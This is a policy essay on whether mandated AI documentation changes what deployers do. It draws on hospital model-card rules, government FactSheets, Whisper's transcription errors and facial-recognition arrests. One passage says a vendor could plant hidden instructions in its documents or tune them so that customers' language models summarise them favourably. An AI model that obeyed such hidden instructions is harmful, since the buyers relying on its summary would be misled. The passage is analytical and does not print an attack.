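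A third-party tester could expose an invented figure by rerunning the vendor's own test. To catch a vendor that had picked flattering résumés, the tester would also need to run the tool on new ones. With 400 qualified applicants who have career gaps, it should find that the tool shortlists about 120. If the vendor's 40% were true, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Recruiters might have to read 1,000 résumés to find those 400 applicants. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours and cost about $4,200 at $50 an hour. The tester should also publish an account of its own work. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for this, covering the audit's context, assumptions and limitations.

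A regulator that demands a vendor's test records and emails can find things no outside test would reveal, such as a trial that the vendor abandoned and then reported as "not tested". The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Colorado's budget for its new law assumes 0.4 of a full-time post, or roughly 700 hours a year. If each investigation took 35 hours, that would be enough time to investigate 20 vendors a year, provided the staff did nothing else.

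The employer could run a cheaper test. It could copy 200 old résumés, remove a year from the job history in each copy to create a gap, and run the originals and copies through the tool separately against the same pool of other applicants. If the tool shortlisted 80 of the originals but only 60 of the copies, the gap itself must have caused most or all of the difference. The employer would not have to judge who was qualified, and at five minutes per copy, the editing would take about 17 hours. The test would not verify the vendor's 40%, because real applicants with gaps may also differ from others in other ways, but it would show how the tool treats gaps in the résumés of the kind of applicants the employer gets. The law should void any contract term that forbids such tests. A hospital would find testing harder, because it would need scans with confirmed diagnoses and staff who could run the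 comparison.

Legislators could combine third-party testing with the lesson from Gujarat for the few figures that matter most. Suppose 300 vendors of hiring tools each paid $1,000 a year into a fund, and the regulator used it to commission 30 tests at $10,000 each, choosing both the vendors and the testers at random. Each vendor would face a 10% chance of a test every year and a 41% chance of at least one in five years. For a vendor with annual sales of $400,000, the fee would be 0.25% of sales. A tester's next contract would not depend on the vendor it was testing. The regulator's own staff could then concentrate on claims that only internal records can disprove, using tips from employees to decide where to start.

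## Whether deployers read what they receive

An employer that never opens the vendor's document doesn't benefit from the shortlisting rate in it, even if the rate is accurate and independently tested. Most investors don't read companies' filings either, but they can still benefit from them because a few professionals read them and trade on what they find, which moves the share price. Software buyers have no equivalent of a share price, so a documentation rule for AI depends much more on who reads the documents and when.

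### Who opens an annual report

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, 2017) uses the SEC's server records to count requests for annual reports. Excluding automated programs, the average company's report received only 28.4 requests in total on the day it appeared and the day after. Many listed companies have thousands of shareholders. The count misses people who used the company's website or a financial data service, and one analyst's download can inform hundreds of clients. Even so, most shareholders probably do not look at the report.

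Professionals deciding on a complicated purchase read more than shareholders do. Neilson and colleagues' download records suggest that at least half of the prospective buyers of car-loan securities opened the loan data before the sale. A hospital group's purchasing department may behave like those buyers, while a shop owner who subscribes to a hiring tool probably behaves more like the shareholders.

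### How a share price informs people who do not read

Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman's *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984) explained how a price can reflect information that most traders lack if an informed minority controls a large share of the trading. Suppose a share costs $50, and a fund's analysts read the company's new filing and conclude that it is worth $45. The fund sells shares it owns or has borrowed until the price is close to $45. Other traders notice the fall and infer that someone has new information. A saver who buys afterwards pays about $45 without having opened the filing. This process can take months, as *Lazy Prices* showed.

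An employer choosing a résumé tool gets no such help. Vendors often negotiate prices privately, so if a bank's experts study the documentation and win a discount, the price does not fall for a small employer. Experts also have less reason to study the documentation, because nobody can bet against a bad hiring tool as the fund bet against the share.

Even if a tool's price reflected all the available information about it, an employer couldn't tell from the price alone whether the tool would work for its own workers. A share is worth roughly the same to everyone who holds it, but a tool that ranks office workers well may be useless for warehouse jobs.

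Attentive customers can still protect the others if the vendor sells everyone the same product. Suppose 500 employers each pay $30,000 a year, and fixing the tool's treatment of career gaps would cost $500,000. If 50 employers read the test results and threaten to leave, the vendor could lose $1.5 million a year and has good reason to fix the tool for everyone. The vendor will probably do nothing if only one employer reads them, because it risks losing only $30,000 a year.

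*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) looked for such a minority among people shopping for software. It tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, usually too briefly to read much of it. At that rate, the vendor with 500 customers could expect one reader at most. This estimate is pessimistic, because an employer spending $30,000 has more at stake than someone buying a cheap program, and test results are more interesting than a licence. Still, the finding shows that we can't assume vendors worry about customers reading what they disclose.

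### Testers, consortia and insurers

Deployers could rely on an independent tester to study the documentation, try the product and publish a rating. But employers could use the rating without paying for it, and a tester paid by vendors has a reason to please them, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A single grade would also have the same weakness as a price, so the tester should publish separate results for different jobs and groups of applicants.

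A procurement consortium, in which many buyers evaluate products together, makes more sense for small deployers. If a competent review of one tool takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, 500 employers would spend $1 million reviewing it separately but only $2,000, or $4 each, reviewing it together. A consortium might also be large enough to refuse undocumented products.

An insurer that covers discrimination claims has its own money at stake and can demand test results before setting a premium. If it charged an employer $2,000 a year with one tool and $6,000 with another, the employer would learn that the insurer considers the second tool riskier, without reading anything else. The premium is the closest substitute for a share price. However, it would reflect only the claims the insurer expects to pay, and most people a tool rejects never sue. Insurers also have few past AI claims on which to base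 premiums, and some have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

These specialists need access to the documents. EDGAR gives everyone access to securities filings, but Colorado's law requires developers to inform only deployers, so a tester or insurer would have to get the documentation from a deployer. Publishing the main results would let specialists read them even when deployers do not.

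### Writing for machine readers

Software already does much of the reading of securities filings. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao et al., 2023) found that automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect many machine readers made their filings easier for software to process. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors' programs then used it to judge a filing's tone. After that, companies with many machine readers cut back on the listed words relative to negative words from an older general list.

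An employer can now ask a language model to compare ten vendors' documents, a task that would take a person days. A vendor could manipulate the comparison by running its draft through the same models its customers use and revising it until the models' summaries sounded reassuring, or by hiding instructions to the model in the document. Just avoiding certain words would not be enough, because current models recognize synonyms.

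Fixed fields leave less room for this, because a rate of 30% has no tone to adjust. A model can also list the fields that a vendor left empty. But it cannot verify the figures, and its summary may omit the one limitation that matters to a particular employer, so somebody should compare the summary with the vendor's first page before signing.

### The federal rule on health software

American hospitals have provided the fullest trial of compulsory model cards. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. From January 2025, certified software had to include 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, such as one that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Each attribute was an item of information about the tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in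 Clinical AI* (2026) groups them into nine subjects:

- the tool's purpose
- details of the tool and its output
- uses to avoid
- the data and other inputs that went into its development
- the steps taken to make it fair
- validation by outsiders
- measures of performance
- maintenance
- the schedule for updates

The software had to make a plain-language description available to its users. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it could display the description directly, let users click through to it, or link to it. A hospital that already used the software could therefore open the description before switching on a new tool, but one still choosing between suppliers would have to ask for it.

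ONC proposed to abolish the cards in December 2025, less than a year after the duty began. It finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule, which also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The repeal takes effect on 28 December.

### The agency's case for repeal

The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, quotes the reasons ONC gave in the proposal. ONC wrote that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It found no research showing that the cards had helped hospitals evaluate AI. Developers of certified software had complained that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to produce cards. ONC also expected the repeal to encourage innovation.

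According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC again said in its final decision that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lower barriers to entry will increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

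The published savings estimate is weak evidence of what the cards cost because it covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, worth about $1.55 billion today if they continue forever and are discounted at 7% a year.

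The claim about use is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of published evidence may only mean that nobody measured use. ONC had counts for other functions. In its Federal Register proposal, it justified removing a different requirement by citing developers' reports of how often clinicians used the required function. Customers of Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software, had used that function to reconcile 66 million medications with patients' existing records. ONC could have asked developers to record how often people opened the cards and what roles those people held.

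The reader's role matters because a few readers can be enough. If five members of a hospital's AI committee read a model card before approving a tool for 2,000 clinicians, the hospital has made an informed decision, even though there is only one reader for every 400 clinicians.

### The objections

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, makes the same argument in The Regulatory Review. He expects the repeal to shift the work from developers to hospitals, which will each have to write their own questions for every tool.

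California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied partly on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office began in 2022. Many hospitals said they depended on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this had reduced bias. Bonta also noted that federal law requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. The cards stated which demographic data a tool used, so hospitals will find that duty harder to meet without them.

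The letter cites a case that shows why the type of reader matters. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their future costs rather than how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A statistician who read "predicts health care costs" on a card might have spotted the problem, but a busy nurse could reasonably have seen nothing wrong.

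Bonta's evidence shows that hospitals want information but does not prove that they use it. His inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. He also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents called transparency important, but that is easy to agree with. The coalition's introduction of its own model cards in 36 health systems is stronger evidence of demand, though ONC could reply that hospitals willing to arrange this for themselves don't need a mandate.

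### Hospitals' capacity to evaluate AI

The best independent figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, before the cards existed. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from their records software supplier, the kind of product the federal rule later covered. Only 61% of hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

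Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to run such tests. The hospitals that most needed the developer's results therefore probably had the fewest staff able to interpret them. Such a hospital could learn from a card that nobody had tested a tool on children, but a card that gave only technical measures of performance would help it less.

### What the health trial can and cannot show

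The trial gives some reason to think that clinicians will not read model cards while treating patients. This is a predictable problem with how the cards are delivered, since a doctor responding to a sepsis warning has no time to study the training data and usually cannot choose another tool. The trial provides very little evidence on whether committees read the cards before approving tools, because nobody measured that.

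The trial was also short, so a hospital partway through a three-year contract in January 2025 might not have had reason to compare suppliers before ONC proposed the repeal. Supporters of the cards could have strengthened their case by documenting purchasing decisions that a card had changed, but they mostly offered evidence of what hospitals wanted.

The repeal gives researchers another chance to study whether deployers use the cards. Some developers will probably keep publishing them and others will stop, so researchers could compare how the two groups' customers choose and test new tools. The groups may differ in other ways, so researchers would need to record the customers' practices soon, while the cards are still compulsory.

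Hospitals can meanwhile write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and record how often staff overrule a tool. The essay cites a Medicare trial of AI that reviews requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, a rate that no document written before the trial could have included.

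### A buyers' coalition and its FactSheet

American state and local governments have formed a consortium like the one small employers would need. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public bodies as members. It asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions, including ones about training data, performance and intended use, and keeps a searchable register of the answers.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on intended use, while 22 received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

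Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although most of these mentioned a way to measure performance. Others gave figures that readers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". When asked about performance, some vendors reported how much time their product saved, which is useful to a buyer but does not show how often the product is wrong.

The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as an advertisement, since customers might first see the product in the public register. Officials wanted to use it to judge quality and risk, but some doubted that their agencies could interpret technical detail. One finance specialist wanted no technical detail and cared only about whether the product solved the problem. Both sides also valued the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation. For example, if a vendor states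 that people review its product's output, an official can ask who reviews it and how.

Vendors also feared that public records laws would expose their methods. One warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Companies that built their products on another developer's model often could not describe its training data because they had never seen a description.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rely on the FactSheet alone and to add independent audits, trials or tests of their own. They suspect that compulsory disclosure would have many of the same problems. Information about underlying models would probably still be missing, because a vendor cannot supply it however strict the law is. It is less certain that test results would still be missing, because the FactSheet is voluntary and its open questions let vendors choose what to discuss.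 Vendors would find it harder to fill a compulsory field for a specific error rate with advertising.

The study is limited as evidence about readers. It did not measure how many officials opened the FactSheets or whether the answers affected purchases. The interviewees came from organisations already interested in the subject. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, which gave them better access but may have made them more sympathetic to its aims.

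### How lawyers and campaigners see these documents

Journalists, lawyers and campaign groups might read documentation on behalf of the people an AI system affects. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed six legal experts and 13 people from civil society organisations, most of them in the United States, between July and October 2023. They showed participants examples of completed documents, such as Google's model cards and Meta's system cards.

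Participants thought the documents valuable but had four main concerns. They believed companies treated the people affected by AI as a secondary audience and documented their most presentable models instead of their riskiest. They worried that policymakers relied too heavily on transparency to bring about change. They also feared that the documents shifted responsibility for safe use from the company to the user. Colorado's way of dividing fault partly supports this last concern, because a vendor there can benefit from documenting conditions its customers are unlikely to meet.

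The study reports the opinions of 19 people, none of whom took part as a buyer of AI, so it cannot show how deployers read such documents. The research also took place at Microsoft, which publishes them, though the findings are unflattering to the industry.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandatory disclosure altogether in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that the disclosures lawmakers have required for loans, medical treatment, online privacy and much else rarely improve people's decisions. For a mandate to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them properly, and people must read them, understand them and use them well. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the mandate would work in only about 17% of cases.

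Ben-Shahar and Schneider also object that lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, while people receive all of them together. A five-page document about a résumé tool seems reasonable by itself, but the employer may also have documents to read about its payroll, security and accounting software. Shorter documents don't fully solve this problem, because simplifying the text does not simplify the decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people generally want advice more than data. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can replace rules that would protect people better. Educated readers benefit most from disclosure, although everyone helps pay for it.

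One reply is that their case mainly concerns ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. A hospital group buys software regularly and can hire an expert, so it has a better chance of completing the five steps. This reply is weaker for a shop owner who buys one hiring tool in ten years. A rule for AI could therefore require developers to give large deployers the full documentation and to write a separate version for the consortia and insurers that advise small deployers.

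Richard Craswell (2013) argues in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* that disclosure can also work by changing what sellers do, an effect missed by tests of whether consumers understand a document. The European loan data supports this argument, because lending improved even though few outside investors were buying. If having to report the 30% rate leads the vendor to fix its tool, applicants benefit even if no employer reads the report.

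Critics of disclosure also have to show that something else would work better. Lawmakers could ban hiring tools that fail a test of equal treatment, so employers wouldn't have to read disclosures about it. But lawmakers would first need to agree on the test, and they would need vendors' results to set the limit. For serious and measurable harms, a minimum standard may well be better than a warning. A standard is harder to write for a tool that works well for office jobs but badly for warehouse jobs, because only the employer knows which jobs it has to fill.

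### Requiring deployers to read

A rule could also require deployers to read what they receive. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security practices, has drafted a requirement that organisations review the model card of any outside AI model before using it. Assessors would check organisations' policies and look for evidence that they follow them.

A signature can satisfy an assessor even if nobody thought about the contents, and a duty to read could help the vendor blame the employer for any limitation mentioned on page 80. Both problems are smaller if the duty covers only a short first page, which the vendor must supply before the contract is signed. The employer could then name the person who read it and record how that person expects each listed limitation to affect its own applicants. This might take an hour for a page with five limitations, and it would be difficult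 to write a statement such as "we receive about 400 applications a year from people with career gaps" without reading the page.

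## Whether disclosed limitations change what deployers do

An employer can read that its résumé tool passes over applicants with career gaps and keep using the ranking as before. Disclosure helps those applicants only if the employer or the vendor then acts differently. The employer might have a recruiter read the résumés that the tool leaves out, or the vendor might improve the tool to avoid publishing a rate of 30%. Economists call changes in the disclosing company's behavior "real effects". Securities research has measured some of these effects, while the best evidence on how recipients respond to AI warnings comes from hospitals and police departments.

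### Mine owners and their safety records

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded. Inspectors had cited its owner over 600 times in the previous year and a half for breaking safety rules, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. Mine owners that file with the SEC must now include their safety records in annual and quarterly reports. They must also file an 8-K whenever they receive an imminent danger order, which signals a particularly serious breach.

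The new duty gave the public no new facts, because the federal mine safety agency already published these records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this overlap to isolate the effect of repeating public information in a more prominent place. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. A general improvement in safety after the explosion would show up in both groups, so the comparison should remove it.

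Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports these figures from a working version of the study that covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Dividing by inspection hours matters because inspectors who stay longer find more violations. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity also fell, by 0.9% relative to mines outside the rule.

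Christensen and his co-authors think investors' awareness is the likely explanation. They call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community", since many investors either never visit the safety agency's website or find its data hard to interpret. When a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website, the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had reported it in an 8-K. Managers who expect such reactions have a reason to make their mines safer.

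Other research casts some doubt on this explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found that share prices did not react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures, and found only limited evidence that they reacted to accidents that killed several people. The findings are compatible if investors respond to an urgent 8-K and ignore a table in a quarterly report. The rule may also have worked inside the companies, by putting the safety records in a document that the chief executive has to certify.

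The explosion could account for part of the improvement. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates fell by 18% to 80% at mines in the same state in the second year after a disaster. Comparing mines owned by listed and private companies removes this effect only if both groups responded equally. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so other listed owners may have felt more pressure than private ones.

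SEC-registered owners were also more likely than others to shut down dangerous mines. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Hans Christensen warns that disclosure rules may leave the riskiest operations to companies that do not file with the SEC. Miners would gain nothing if a less careful owner reopened the same mine.

The study is still the best evidence that where a fact appears can change a company's behaviour. If the résumé vendor has put its 30% rate in a technical appendix, it might improve the tool once a rule requires the rate on the first page of every sales proposal. The European banks that had to report on each loan also seem to have lent more carefully.

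### Conflict minerals

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act was much less successful. Congress believed that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo were funding their wars by selling minerals. The SEC's 2012 rule requires companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to ask where the metal came from. If it may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, they must investigate whether it benefited armed groups. The first reports were due in 2014.

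*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found that companies changed their supply chains. Violence fell in territories with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but rose in territories with gold mines.

Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*. They compared mining territories in eastern Congo where armed groups were known to operate with other territories in the region, from 2004 to 2022. The Act raised the likelihood of violent events by 69% in affected territories with an average number of gold mines, but they found no measurable effect for the other three minerals. They suggest that armed groups fought harder over gold because it is easy to carry and difficult to trace.

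The studies disagree partly about when the policy began. Baik and colleagues date it from the first reports in 2014, but Rockmore and colleagues date it from July 2010, when the Act became law, because people reacted long before anyone filed a report. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had no connection to the conflict. Violence in the affected territories rose relative to the others after 2010 and did not visibly jump in 2014.

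This timing suggests that the ban and the boycott did more damage than the reports. It also means the 69% does not measure the effect of disclosure alone. The affected territories include all of North and South Kivu, so any other conflict that flared up there after 2010 could have influenced the figure. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) also concluded that peace and security had not improved under the rule, but it is probably not independent confirmation, since Rockmore and colleagues work for the federal government and thank the official who is the GAO report's contact.

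An electronics company could not end the fighting in eastern Congo the way a mine owner can repair its own mine, so the easiest way for it to file a clean report was to buy minerals elsewhere. Similarly, an AI vendor that had to publish poor results for rural clinics might stop selling to them. Its published record would improve, but the clinics might turn to a tool with no documentation.

### OpenAI's warning about Whisper

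Whisper is a free, downloadable OpenAI model that turns speech into text. In its model card, *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, OpenAI recommends against using Whisper "in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could have serious results. OpenAI also discloses that the model may produce text nobody spoke, and that its accuracy varies with speakers' accents and may vary with their age. The company advises users to test the model in their own setting first. OpenAI does not state in the card how often the model invents text.

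Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. One study of Whisper had found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clear audio clips, or about 1.4%. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined recordings from a research archive and judged nearly 40% of the hallucinations they found to be harmful or concerning, including an invented drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

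OpenAI wrote its model card for people who download Whisper, which here meant Nabla, so the hospitals did not simply ignore a warning. Nabla knew that Whisper invents text, had adapted the model to medical language, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. People can disagree about whether writing a medical note is a "decision-making context", since the clinician makes the decisions but the next doctor may rely on the note. Because the warning is so loosely worded, each company in the chain can conclude that it applies to somebody else.

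Nabla's deletion of the original audio is harder to defend. The company said its tool erased the recordings for data safety reasons, but this meant a clinician who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory. If a developer discloses that its model invents text, a product built on that model should keep the recording at least until the clinician has approved the note.

The hospitals may still have been right to use the tool. Doctors also make mistakes in notes they type themselves, and Burke and Schellmann point out that confidentiality makes it hard to know how the transcripts affect patients. A hospital could have settled the question by comparing a few hundred notes with their recordings, the kind of test OpenAI recommended.

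OpenAI's warning was still in place in August 2026, when people had downloaded this version of Whisper 7.8 million times in a month. Other companies that distribute the model have weakened the warning or left it to OpenAI:

| Where a vendor gets Whisper | What it learns about high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paid service | OpenAI prohibits certain high-stakes uses |
| OpenAI's free download | OpenAI recommends against them |
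| Microsoft's model catalogue | Microsoft advises caution |
| NVIDIA's version | NVIDIA calls it "ready for commercial use" and refers readers to OpenAI's card |

The first row comes from OpenAI's reply to Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. Microsoft's wording is in its catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, and NVIDIA's is in its model card for a version adapted to NVIDIA software. A hospital's vendor could therefore read anything from a ban to an endorsement of essentially the same technology. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every company that redistributes a model to include the developer's stated limitations unchanged.

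Many vendors get no warning about unsuitable uses. Mamirov and colleagues checked 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and only about 60% listed any.

### Facial recognition matches that were only leads

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. The state police, who ran the search, had written on their report that the match was "an investigative lead only" and did not justify an arrest. A detective put Williams's photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. Police held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, also after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up.

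ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States to line-ups of this kind. The software searches a database for the face most similar to the culprit's, so if the culprit is not in the database, it may return an innocent person who looks like them. A witness who sees that photo beside less similar faces will tend to choose it. The choice looks like a second piece of evidence, but it results from the same resemblance that produced the match. The warning on Williams's report said that a match was not enough, but did not explain that a line-up would add very little to it.

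The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police ignored standards after facial recognition matches. Officers treated matches as evidence of guilt and did little or no further investigation, according to the newspaper's summary for the Online Journalism Awards. Some departments make this hard to notice, and a defence lawyer who does not know about the software cannot question the match. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, for example, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

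These cases cannot be used to estimate how often officers disregard the warning, because journalists and lawyers hear about wrongful arrests but are unlikely to hear about an officer who drops a weak lead. Poor placement of the warning cannot explain Williams's arrest, since the warning was on the report that identified him. Incentives are a more likely explanation, because an arrest helps an officer close a case and the person arrested suffers most of the harm if it is a mistake.

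People who accept these findings still disagree about the remedy. EFF, a digital rights group, wants to ban police use of facial recognition, whether or not it is accurate. The trade publication Biometric Update ran an article headlined *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*.

Detroit took a course between these positions when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Officers now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold the line-up. This rule is much more useful than the original notice because it forbids the shortcut officers had been taking.

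Detroit's settlement does not bind other police departments. The Daily Record (2026) reported in April on a woman jailed in Maryland after a facial recognition error. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told the newspaper that officers who request a warrant without mentioning the software hide the unreliable part of their investigation.

### Experiments on documentation

Researchers have run few experiments on whether documentation changes what people do with AI. The largest dataset is in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face. Only 42.8% had model cards, but those repositories received 90.5% of all downloads, so the average documented model had almost 13 times as many downloads as the average undocumented one. This doesn't show that the cards attracted users, since developers are probably more likely to document models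 they expect to be popular.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that people prefer documented models, but download counts don't show whether they chose a more suitable model or used it more carefully. Disclosing a serious limitation should sometimes reduce downloads.

In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a task involving a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a document describing it. Those 11 opened the document and raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The sample is small, and people may read more conscientiously when a researcher is watching than they do at work.

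The most encouraging result for a documentation rule comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, 2023). The study's 225 participants used AI advice to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some also saw descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could make participants more accurate by leading them to overrule the AI more where it was weak and rely on it more where it was strong. The résumé vendor's figure for applicants with career gaps is the same type of description, but recruiters would have to remember it for months and would rarely find out whether they had been right to overrule the tool.

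Changing how people use AI advice may work better than giving them more information about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that interrupted people's habit of accepting AI advice, for instance by making them decide before they saw it. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI only explained its recommendations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a vendor that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave those designs out.

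All these experiments studied individuals. None tracked whether an organisation chose a different tool, changed a setting or assigned more staff to check the output after reading a document.

### From a notice to a changed hiring process

A warning has to get past several obstacles before an employer acts on it. Suppose that 500 employers use the résumé tool and that the vendor sends them all a notice about career gaps. The shares below are invented, and each applies to the employers that got past the previous step:

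| Step | Share that gets past it | Employers left |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the notice | 90% | 450 |
| Opens it | 50% | 225 |
| Understands it | 60% | 135 |
| Can change its hiring process | 50% | about 68 |
| Has enough reason to | 40% | 27 |

Only 27 employers, or 5.4%, change anything, even though no step stops more than 60% of the employers that reach it. In Williams's case, the process failed at the last step, since the detective had the warning and could have looked for other evidence. With Whisper, many of the clinicians may never have received the warning.

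On the same figures, real effects could help more people than employers acting on the notice. At 50 applicants a year for each employer, the total shortfall is 25,000 people. The 27 employers that act can help at most 1,350 of them. If the vendor reduced the shortfall by 13%, the proportion by which mining injuries fell, it would help 3,250, because its change would reach every customer, including those that never open the notice.

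Lawmakers can also make it more likely that employers act. The next table changes one share at a time and then combines the changes. Its figures are again invented:

| Remedy | Step it affects | Assumed change | Employers that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 5.4% |
| Duty to respond to the notice | Opening it | 50% to 90% | 9.7% |
| Named official with authority over hiring | Being able to change the process | 50% to 80% | 8.6% |
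| Liability for ignoring the warning | Having enough reason to | 40% to 80% | 10.8% |
| All three together | All of the above | All of the above | 31.1% |

Under a duty to respond, the employer would have to tell the vendor what it will do about each limitation before the vendor activates the tool. "No change, because we already read every résumé" would be an acceptable answer. Some employers would write anything to get the tool working, so the duty would do little to change the behavior of those that have no reason to care about the limitations.

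Sending the notice to a named official helps when the person who would otherwise read it has no power to act on it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Once its high-risk rules apply, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could then not leave oversight to a junior technician who has no authority to switch the system off.

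Liability gives the employer a reason to act, but only if the people who make the decision bear the cost. Detroit paid Williams, but the payment did not reduce the detective's own budget. The law should also hold deployers liable only for ignoring warnings they can realistically follow.

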